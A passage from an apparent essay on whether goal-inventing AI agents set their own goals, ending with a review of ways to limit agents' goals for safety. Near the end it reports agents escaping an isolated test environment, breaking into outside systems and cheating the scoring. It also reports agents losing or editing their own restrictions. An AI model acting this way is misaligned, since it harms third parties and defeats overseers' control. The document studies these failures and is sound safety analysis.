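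## Whether humans too choose from goals evolution gave them

In every system whose goal-setting parts we compared, the designer supplied the quantity that guides the choice of goals, such as learning progress or rarity. People did not choose their starting points either. Nobody decides to feel hunger, to see light but not radio waves, or to find a closed box more interesting than an open one. If this doesn't stop people from setting their own goals, it is unclear why a designer's choices should stop a machine from doing the same.

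This is the *parity objection*. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Evolution fixed people's basic drives, their senses and their curiosity, and people had no say in it.
2. People still set some of their own goals.
3. So an agent can set its own goals even if something else fixed its starting drives and limits.
4. A designer who fixes a machine's goal space and selection criterion does what evolution did to people, in every respect that matters here.
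5. So a designed goal space does not by itself rule out self-determination.

Opponents who think human goals go beyond anything evolution could have set deny step 1, and sceptics about free will deny step 2. Most other opponents deny step 4, pointing to a difference between designers and evolution or between machines and organisms.

### Rewards that come from selection

Step 1 includes the claim that evolution can produce curiosity, although being curious does not in itself produce offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed how this could happen. They separate an agent's reward, which drives its learning, from its *fitness*, which scores its whole life. The best reward function for an agent is

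r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is an average over the environments the agent might be born into.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Under the best one, a hungry agent lost 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and only 0.01 if it was not. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some functions made water so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough.

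The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. The grid held two boxes, and an agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at once, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for opening a box than for doing anything else. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it had already learned to open them when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for food had to start learning about boxes at that point.

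So selection for one thing can favour agents that pursue something else. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that there is no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. The experiments are much weaker evidence about human evolution, because Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward function in a list instead of simulating evolution, and they built a small world in which playing with boxes would later be useful.

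### How people choose what to learn

If people inherited something like the arm's learning-progress rule, it should show in what they choose to practise. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed 382 people who played an online game in which they guessed which of two foods a monster liked. The game had four activities, each with its own family of monsters. In three families the monster's features determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answer was random. After 15 compulsory rounds of each activity, players could choose freely among the activities for 250 rounds.

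The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other group no aim. The table shows how the groups divided their time.

| Activity | No aim given (186 people) | Told to learn (196 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Middle rule | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest rule | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

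Ten and colleagues then modelled the appeal of an activity as

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP,

where PC is the player's recent share of correct guesses, LP is the recent change in that share, and the two weights differ from person to person. Suppose a player is right 90% of the time at one activity, with no change, and 60% of the time at another, up by 20 percentage points. With weights of 1 and 0, the first activity is more appealing, by 0.9 to 0.6. With weights of 1 and 2, the second wins, by 1.0 to 0.9.

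Excluding 17 people who mastered nothing, the model with both progress and difficulty fitted better than a model with either alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. Players whose choices mostly followed progress were also more likely to master all three learnable activities than those whose choices mostly followed difficulty (64% versus 35%). But the average weight on progress was small, at 0.06 and 0.08 in the two groups, and the weights varied so much between people that many were probably negative. Learning progress seems to be one influence on what people practise, and a minor one for some.

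The weight on correct guesses averaged 0.26 among people given no aim, who tended to choose what they were good at, and −0.23 among people told to learn, who tended to choose what they got wrong. A few sentences of instruction apparently reversed part of the criterion, whereas an engineer would have to rewrite the formula in CURIOUS to get the same change.

Young children show a similar pattern. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. They preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Researchers have not settled which formula for learning progress people follow. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the usual formula should count losses of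 skill as well as gains, and calls for new experiments to distinguish between the interpretations.

None of this shows that the tendency is innate, since four-year-olds have had time to learn a good deal from parents and toys. But the parity between humans and artificial agents doesn't depend on innateness, because a child whose upbringing shaped her curiosity still didn't choose it.

### Goals with no obvious use

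The monster game offered only four activities, but outside the laboratory people take up goals that nobody would think to list. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024) argue in *In praise of folly* that such goals are valuable even when foolish or impossible, because a goal gives structure to thinking, and working out how to meet it may lead to ideas and plans that are useful for other things.

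Young children make tasks harder for themselves when they play. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil or a box of stickers, once as a favour and once as a game. Some pencils were within easy reach and others were high on a wall, and a spiral path on the floor led to the stickers. When the task was a favour, 82% of the children took the easy way. When it was a game, 66% chose a harder one. Nearly all of those who took the spiral kept to it, so they were not behaving at random. One child went round it five times and at one point put the stickers back to go round again.

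The researchers had suggested playing and provided the spiral, so the children were partly choosing among options adults had given them. But going round five times was the child's own idea.

People can also treat almost anything as a reward, though learning from a new kind of reward can be harder. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, had people learn which key to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds a correct answer earned a point, and in others it produced an abstract pattern that had just appeared on screen labelled "goal". The 54 people analysed could learn from the patterns, but less well than from points, and they did worse as the number of different goal patterns rose from one to four. In a second experiment, with 51 people, learning was better when one simple feature, such as colour, was enough to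 identify all the goals. Molinaro and Collins suggest that holding a new goal in mind uses working memory until the person can reduce it to a simple rule.

Findings like these count against the idea that evolution gave people a list of goals. They fit better with a general ability to attach value to anything a person can represent, along with some inherited likes and limits. Step 1 of the parity objection still holds, because it concerns drives, senses and curiosity, not a list of goals. But human goals look more like those of an agent that writes its goals in English or Python than like the six numbers the block-moving arm uses.

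Even the persistence that separates a person from the arm may be inherited. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, propose that people's tendency to stick with a chosen goal saves mental effort, protects plans from distractions and keeps people going when rewards are far off. If they are right, people did not choose this tendency, just as they did not choose to feel hunger.

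### Designers have intentions

Engineers build machines for a purpose, but evolution did not produce humans for one. One might therefore say that a machine's goals belong to its engineers, while a person's goals belong only to that person. Philosophers have tested ideas like this with stories about manipulation, mostly to work out what moral responsibility requires.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a world where earlier events settle all later ones. She assembles a human zygote because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, thinks clearly and acts on his own judgement. Many people feel that he isn't free, because Diana arranged it all. According to the argument, he doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else in such a world, whose choices were also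 inevitable from conception, so nobody there is free. Mele takes this argument seriously but does not endorse its conclusion.

Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), reaches a similar point through four cases about Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his thinking from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him to be selfish at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible in only one of them, and concludes that he is not responsible in any of the four.

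*Compatibilists*, who think that freedom can exist in a deterministic world, reply in two ways. Michael McKenna takes the cases in reverse order, starting with an ordinary man in a deterministic world. If that man can be responsible for what he does, and no relevant difference separates him from Plum, then Plum may be responsible even when neuroscientists have shaped him. Others look for a relevant difference between manipulated and ordinary people. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias trace a decision to whatever it depends on most reliably as circumstances vary. They argue that this is Diana's intention in Ernie's case, but an ordinary person's own deliberation in hers.

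If McKenna is right, a designer's intention doesn't by itself take away self-determination, and step 4 stands. One of Pereboom's cases also supports this, though he draws the opposite conclusion from it. He replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effects. Plum's thoughts are the same in both versions, so it's hard to see how his control over them could differ.

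Deery and Nahmias's reply is more useful here because it raises the question of how closely an agent's goals follow its designer's intentions. The arm's designer is not much like Diana. She chose the six numbers and the learning-progress rule, but she didn't pick the arrangement the arm would practise on its five-hundredth attempt, and she would have built the same arm whatever that turned out to be. Likewise, nobody specified that Singh and colleagues' agent should be rewarded for opening boxes; that reward came from a search for fitness. An engineer who trains a system until it pursues one particular goal is much closer to Diana.

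Designers can also keep control after the machine is running. Evolution can't step in when people use contraception, but an engineer who dislikes a machine's new goals can retrain it the next day. A machine under constant correction resembles Plum in the first case more than it resembles a person. But this difference concerns what the designer does later and has little to do with who drew up the original goal space.

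### Organisms that keep themselves alive

Another reason to reject step 4 is that evolution didn't give organisms their goals from outside. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, point out that natural evolution operates on systems that are already autonomous. They call a system autonomous if its processes keep one another going and would each run down without the others. The clearest example is a living cell, whose chemistry maintains the membrane that holds the chemistry together. The limits on what the cell can do come partly from its own activity. A machine that was completely specified by its designer and can't rebuild itself can only follow the laws in its design, however flexibly it behaves.

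Di Paolo and Iizuka built a simulated agent to show how not to model autonomy. The agent moved left and right under falling shapes. When a signal was set to 0, it caught circles and avoided diamonds, and when the signal was set to 1, it did the reverse. They then added a small oscillating circuit that set the signal based on the circuit's own rhythm and what the agent saw. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes avoided them, as if choosing its own goals. But the circuit could just as well have steered the agent by remote control from another room.

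Their second agent had no such circuit, and no single part of it set the goal. It could approach either of two lights, and its neural connections changed whenever its neurons' activity left two preset ranges, one linked to each light. In a series of 100 trials, it went to light B for about 25, then to light A for about 35, before switching again. While a preference was strong, the agent kept to it almost wherever the lights were. Between preferences, it went to whichever light its position favoured. Di Paolo and Iizuka don't call this agent autonomous, because the ranges were fixed and somewhat arbitrary.

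The remote-control argument seems too strong. Surgeons could in principle move the part of a person's brain that regulates hunger to another room and connect it by radio, and her hunger would still be hers. Where the part that sets the goals is located probably matters less than whether the rest of the system can affect it. In the first agent, the circuit responds to what the agent sees, but not to any record of how its earlier choices turned out.

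The point about self-maintenance is better because it identifies something organisms have and the arm lacks, and it explains why anything matters to an organism at all. It is less clear that every goal has to come from staying alive, since someone might aim to park in every space of a car park, which doesn't help them survive. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow for forms of self-determination that metabolism makes possible but doesn't control, and they leave open whether something that doesn't physically build itself could have them.

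They also don't think artificial autonomy is impossible. The designer's job would be to set up conditions in which a system can form and sustain itself, which may take more skill. They describe an experiment in which researchers simulated the evolution of robots that could find a target by learning whether a light was near the target or far from it. When the researchers selected robots only for finding targets, the robots evolved a fixed habit, such as always turning left, and succeeded half the time. They began to learn only after the researchers gave early generations extra credit for approaching the light. Leaving the details to artificial evolution gave the designers less to do in some respects but more in others.

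### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) go further in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, arguing that finding new goals depends on finding new *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody can list all such uses in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another. The three conclude that organisms can handle affordances in general but no algorithm can, and that AI as researchers now build it therefore cannot reach general intelligence. If they are right, people are not choosing from a fixed space, and parity fails at step 1 as well as step 4.

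Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A simple program can print every string of letters in order of length, and it will eventually print a description of any use that anyone could describe in English. The program can't determine which descriptions are true of a real screwdriver. People can't always do this in advance either, so they try things out, as a robot also can.

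The argument also holds machines to a higher standard than people. No person has found every use of a screwdriver, so an agent's failure to find them all doesn't show that it never finds a new one. The island agent's mid-jump throw, for example, was new even to the researchers. A defender of the argument could answer that the island's code had already fixed everything that could happen there, while the real world has no such code. But then the new possibilities come from the world, and a robot in a real kitchen would have access to them too, as far as its sensors and body allowed.

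This leaves a more limited difference, which may still be large in practice. People have varied senses, skilful hands, and needs that make some discoveries matter to them. Current machines mostly lack these, but engineers could supply some.

### If nobody sets their own goals

Parity can also lower our view of people instead of raising our view of machines. Galen Strawson's 1994 paper *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* offers a reason to think it should. People do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for a choice, a person would have to be responsible for the way she is. She would have to have chosen to be that way, using some principles of choice. But she would be responsible for those principles only if she had chosen them too, using earlier ones, and so on without end. Nobody can complete this series, so nobody is ultimately responsible for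 anything. The argument works whether or not the world is deterministic.

Applied to goals, Strawson's argument counts against step 2. A person chooses a career because of what she already cares about, and if we go back far enough, we reach cares she didn't choose. The arm's series is very short because it ends at the learning-progress rule, but on Strawson's view a longer series is no better if it also ends in something nobody chose.

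The regress is hard to fault as an argument about ultimate responsibility. It is a weaker objection to self-determination as we defined it, which requires only that an agent contribute something its makers had not already settled. Schmidtz's picture of starting ends as a launching pad also assumes that people begin with ends they did not choose. Nobody chooses their first beliefs either, yet one student can work out a proof for herself while another copies it. A sceptic can fairly reply that the first student's talent was also a matter of luck, but she still did reasoning that the other student did not.

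### How far parity reaches

The comparison with humans can answer the complaint that a designer fixed an agent's options, but it can't show that the agent does anything with those options that counts as self-determination. A thermostat also has a designed range of temperatures, and no one thinks it sets its own goals. To show self-determination, we need evidence about the agent itself.

Such evidence does little to show that the arm sets its own goals. People in the monster game changed what they looked for when the researchers gave them a reason to learn, and they could have ignored the request. The arm has a single rule and can't respond to a reason for changing it. This would be true even if the arm had evolved instead of being built by engineers.

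## Limiting the goal space for safety

The block-moving arm will never set itself the goal of throwing a block at someone, because its six numbers describe only positions on a table. This limit also keeps it from aiming for a tower, but it gives the designer some control over what the arm tries to do. Designers of more capable agents have to decide how much of that control to keep.

### Ways to limit an agent's goals

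Designers mostly use five methods, often several at once:

- *A closed list.* The designer writes down every goal, and the agent chooses among them. Someone can check each goal beforehand, but only if the list is short. Checking the arm's 970,200 arrangements at ten seconds each would take 112 days without a break.
- *A restricted goal language.* The designer fixes the words and the ways of combining them, as in XLand. Checking the words is quicker than checking every goal, but harmless words can form a harmful goal, such as "put the towel on the stove".
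- *A filter.* The agent proposes goals, and a program or a language model rejects some of them. The goal space stays the same, but the rejected goals drop out of the support.
- *Human approval.* A person accepts or rejects each goal before the agent starts on it.
- *Limits on time and resources.* The designer caps how long the agent may work, how much force it may use, where it may go or which tools it has. These limits apply whatever the goal is.

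A closed list or a restricted language prevents the agent from ever stating an excluded goal. With a filter, the risk of adopting a harmful goal grows as the agent proposes more goals. If one proposed goal in a thousand is harmful and gets past the filter, an agent that proposes 1,000 goals has a 63% chance of adopting at least one harmful goal.

### AutoRT

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a Google DeepMind system that used versions of most of these methods on real robots. Each robot had one arm and drove around an office building looking for objects to handle. It then went through four steps:

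1. A vision model described the scene and listed objects in it.
2. A language model read the description and a set of written rules, and proposed tasks.
3. A language model compared each task with the rules. It either rejected the task or assigned it to a simple picking program, a learned policy called RT-2, or a person operating the robot by remote control.
4. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

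Ahn and colleagues call the rules a "robot constitution". The first is that a robot may not injure a human being. Others rule out tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, that need two arms, or that require lifting anything heavier than a book.

The goal language depended on who or what would carry out the task. For the picking program, a task was the word "pick" followed by an object. Tasks for RT-2 followed one of seven patterns, such as "move x near y". For human operators, the language model could propose any task and was prompted to propose complex and creative ones.

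The robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and they had to stay within a set area. Staff removed unsafe objects in advance, and each person typically supervised three to five robots. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. The picking program made about 95% of these attempts.

To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks and found 31 that were unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, along with 28 of the 228 suitable tasks, so the share of suitable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. The 14 unsuitable tasks that passed the filter were all meant for human operators, who turned them down. Ahn and colleagues attribute these misses to the demand for variety in the prompt used to generate tasks for operators.

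A harder test used five scenes containing lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were suitable.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | No filter | Filter without the rules | Filter with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
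| Includes the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Without the rules, a language model was useless for checking tasks. Using the rules at either step helped, but when the system used them at both, five of the 30 tasks that passed were still unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the robots still need some human supervision.

A restricted language didn't guarantee sensible goals either. When the researchers paired random verbs from a fixed list with objects in the scene, only 52% of the tasks were feasible, and some were nonsense, such as "open keyboard". When the language model proposed tasks without any guidance about what kind to propose, 83% were feasible.

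### Screening since AutoRT

People can't anticipate every hazard when they write rules by hand, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write the rules. The models edited photographs of ordinary scenes to add a danger, such as a small child next to the robot. They then proposed good and bad instructions for each scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. With the best set of generated rules, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with hand-written rules or no rules. Automatic revision raised the score of one set from 68.7% to 80.6%. Sermanet and colleagues also found that long, detailed rules were more robust than short, general ones when the model applying them was adversarial or compromised.

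*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a later benchmark from the same line of work, which also tests whether models respect the limits of a particular robot body. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated these limits at least 30% of the time when it also had to reason about physics and images. Those models are now about a year old. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind describes its newest reasoning model for robots as its safest so far, and adds a test of whether such a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for help when unsure. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

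The timing of a robot's safety check may matter as much as what the robot knows. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a robot arm received 15 hazardous assignments. It attempted all of them and completed four, failing at the other 11 only because the arm was clumsy. When the researchers asked it about the tasks separately, it identified the harm and who was at risk every time, but it had mentioned the harm in only three of 464 calls while acting. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven recent models and found a similar gap between refusing in text and refusing while controlling a robot.

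People assigned these tasks, but the result probably also applies to goals that an agent sets for itself. It supports screening each task in a separate step, as AutoRT does. Separate checks still miss some unsafe actions, and the number depends on the planning model. *LEASH* (2026) tests a gate between a robot's planner and its actions. The gate let through between 25 and 33 unsafe actions when GPT-6 Luna did the planning, and 13 when Gemini 4 Argon did.

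### The case against open-ended goals

AutoRT's robots worked in a few buildings with familiar kinds of objects. Screening is harder if an agent keeps inventing new kinds of goals. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, an open-ended system always goes on to produce things that are harder to predict for anyone who stops learning about it. In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that, for this reason, a single safety check can't establish that such a system will be safe later.

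They write the risk of a future product A, which could be a goal, as

R_t(A) = E[ h(A) | M_t ],

where h(A) is the harm it would do and M_t is what the overseer knows at time t. The overseer accepts A if this expected harm is at most some threshold ε. Suppose ε is 0.01. A tower of soft blocks might have a risk of 0.001, and a tower of bricks over a walkway a risk of 0.05. An overseer who approved the agent after seeing only the first goal would have approved too much.

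Both risks in this example are estimates made at time t, so the overseer could have foreseen the danger by thinking of the second goal. The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the overseer wrongly rates a harmful goal as safe.

A very unpredictable program can also be harmless, for example if it only composes ever stranger melodies. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system will become misaligned. Their argument also relies on the premise that some of the goals the agent might invent are harmful. That is a reason for a designer to exclude those goals from the space, but not to prevent novelty in general, and Sheth and colleagues do not call for broad restrictions on open-ended research.

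They also describe two reported incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent. In one, the agent was supposed to ask before acting on a user's email. It lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory, and began deleting messages. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. In both cases, the agent could lose or edit the rules meant to limit it.

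Sheth and colleagues claim, without proof, that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Results from AutoRT suggest this isn't always true. Adding rules to the prompt raised the number of suitable tasks from 9 to 35 out of 50 without reducing the number of proposals, though nobody measured whether the proposals became less varied. The trade-off seems more likely to hold once a designer has made the easy improvements.

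*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why such systems are difficult to control. What the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue can all differ. Natural selection favoured reproduction, for example, yet people use contraception. The designer of an open-ended search sets only the rewards and the conditions, much as a regulator does for an economy, and so influences the agents' goals only indirectly.

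Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including knowledge of how to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may know about it, which probably slows progress badly. The researchers don't know how to get the benefits of the open society without its dangers. Past attempts to control living systems have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused great ecological damage.

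They also think it may be good for agents to depart from the incentives that produced them. People came to value justice and creativity for their own sakes, though evolution did not select for this directly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people judge the result by human values. An agent that departed from its designers' incentives might be just as pleased with values that people would find terrible.

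### Whether overseers can keep up

Defenders of open-ended systems can point out that the definition also requires learnability. If seeing more of a system's past always helps an observer predict its behavior, overseers who keep watching should keep getting better at predicting it.

They could still fall behind. Suppose an overseer who has seen t goals predicts goal T with an average loss of

ℓ(t,T) = T − t/2.

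The loss rises with T and falls with t, so the system counts as both novel and learnable. The overseer's loss for goal 101 is 96 after it has seen 10 goals and 51 after it has seen 100. Over the same period, its loss for the very next goal rises from 6 to 51, so it becomes worse at predicting what the agent will do next even though it has learned a great deal. Other formulas that meet the definition keep the loss for the next goal constant, so the definition doesn't determine whether an attentive overseer will stay able to predict the agent's next goal.

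Limited human memory is a further problem. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads a series of ever more complex Wikipedia articles and eventually starts to forget the earlier ones, so a longer history no longer helps her. They add that an artificial system with a better memory might still understand its own discoveries after people no longer could. Sheth and colleagues suggest AI overseers that learn alongside the agent, but people would then have to trust the overseers as well.

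### What limits cost

Another reply is that a bounded system will miss discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that for many years researchers did not recognise the potential of deep neural networks. An overseer who approved only goals that seemed promising might have rejected the work that led to these networks.

The objection to tight limits is a good one, but many discoveries have come from systems with narrow goals. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go, and it still surprised experts, though Hughes and colleagues note that the rules of the game made its search manageable. AutoRT's narrow goals also proved useful for training. When Ahn and colleagues trained another robot policy on the data, its success at picking things up from different heights rose from 0 of 24 attempts to 3 of 24. It stayed at 0 when they used only the data from human operators, whose tasks were the most varied.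 These numbers are too small to settle anything, but I see no sign in them that the most open goals were the most valuable.

### Subgoals outside the limits

Limiting an agent's final goals doesn't limit what it does to achieve them. The block-moving arm might sweep a glass off the table because the glass is in the way of the red block, even though "break the glass" is not in its goal space. The problem grows as the agent becomes more capable, because it can find more ways to reach the same goal.

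A serious example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got around the controls, compromised parts of its research infrastructure and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

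OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents worked in separate environments. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

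Nobody had let these agents choose their own final goals. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the agents acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". On this account, the break-in was a subgoal. A smaller goal space would not have prevented it, because people had already chosen the agents' tasks.

OpenAI also calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which suggests a somewhat different explanation. If the agents were trying to get a passing score by any means, their final goal was not quite the one people thought they had assigned. In that case, limiting how goals are worded would fail for a second reason, because an agent can accept the wording and pursue something else.

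Overseers did not keep up either, although they had time. The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

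### Which parts to restrict

Restricting the goal format is a good way to limit a robot with a few simple skills, because the format is easy to check and the robot can do little beyond what its goals specify. For an agent that can write programs and use the internet, limits on actions are probably more useful, because they apply to final goals and subgoals alike. The OpenClaw incidents suggest that these limits must be placed where the agent can't change them. They can also fail, as OpenAI's isolation did, so someone has to watch the agent and be able to stop it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company plans tighter confinement, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and changes to how it trains them.

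The goal-achievement function deserves almost as much protection, because an agent that can influence its own score has a reason to manipulate the score instead of doing the task. The function can also depend on how the agent reached its goal, for example by giving the arm no reward if anything but a block moved.

The selection criterion also affects safety. AutoRT's filter missed unsuitable tasks only where the prompt encouraged variety, so a designer might allow less novelty where mistakes would be serious. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each new product may differ from the last. This would give overseers more time, but small changes can still add up, as they did when Skew-Fit's agent gradually spread its goals over four rooms.

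The evidence for this ranking is thin. None of these studies tested the same goal-inventing agent under a closed list, a restricted language and a filter, and measured both the harm and the useful discoveries. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a suitable kind of test, in which a search would have to find good solutions in some categories without ever finding good ones in a forbidden set. Six years later, Sheth and colleagues were still calling for safety benchmarks designed for open-ended systems.

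The causes of the July incident are also unclear. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, though the behaviour had begun in May. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If training taught the agents to seek a passing score by any means, tighter confinement alone would not remove that tendency.
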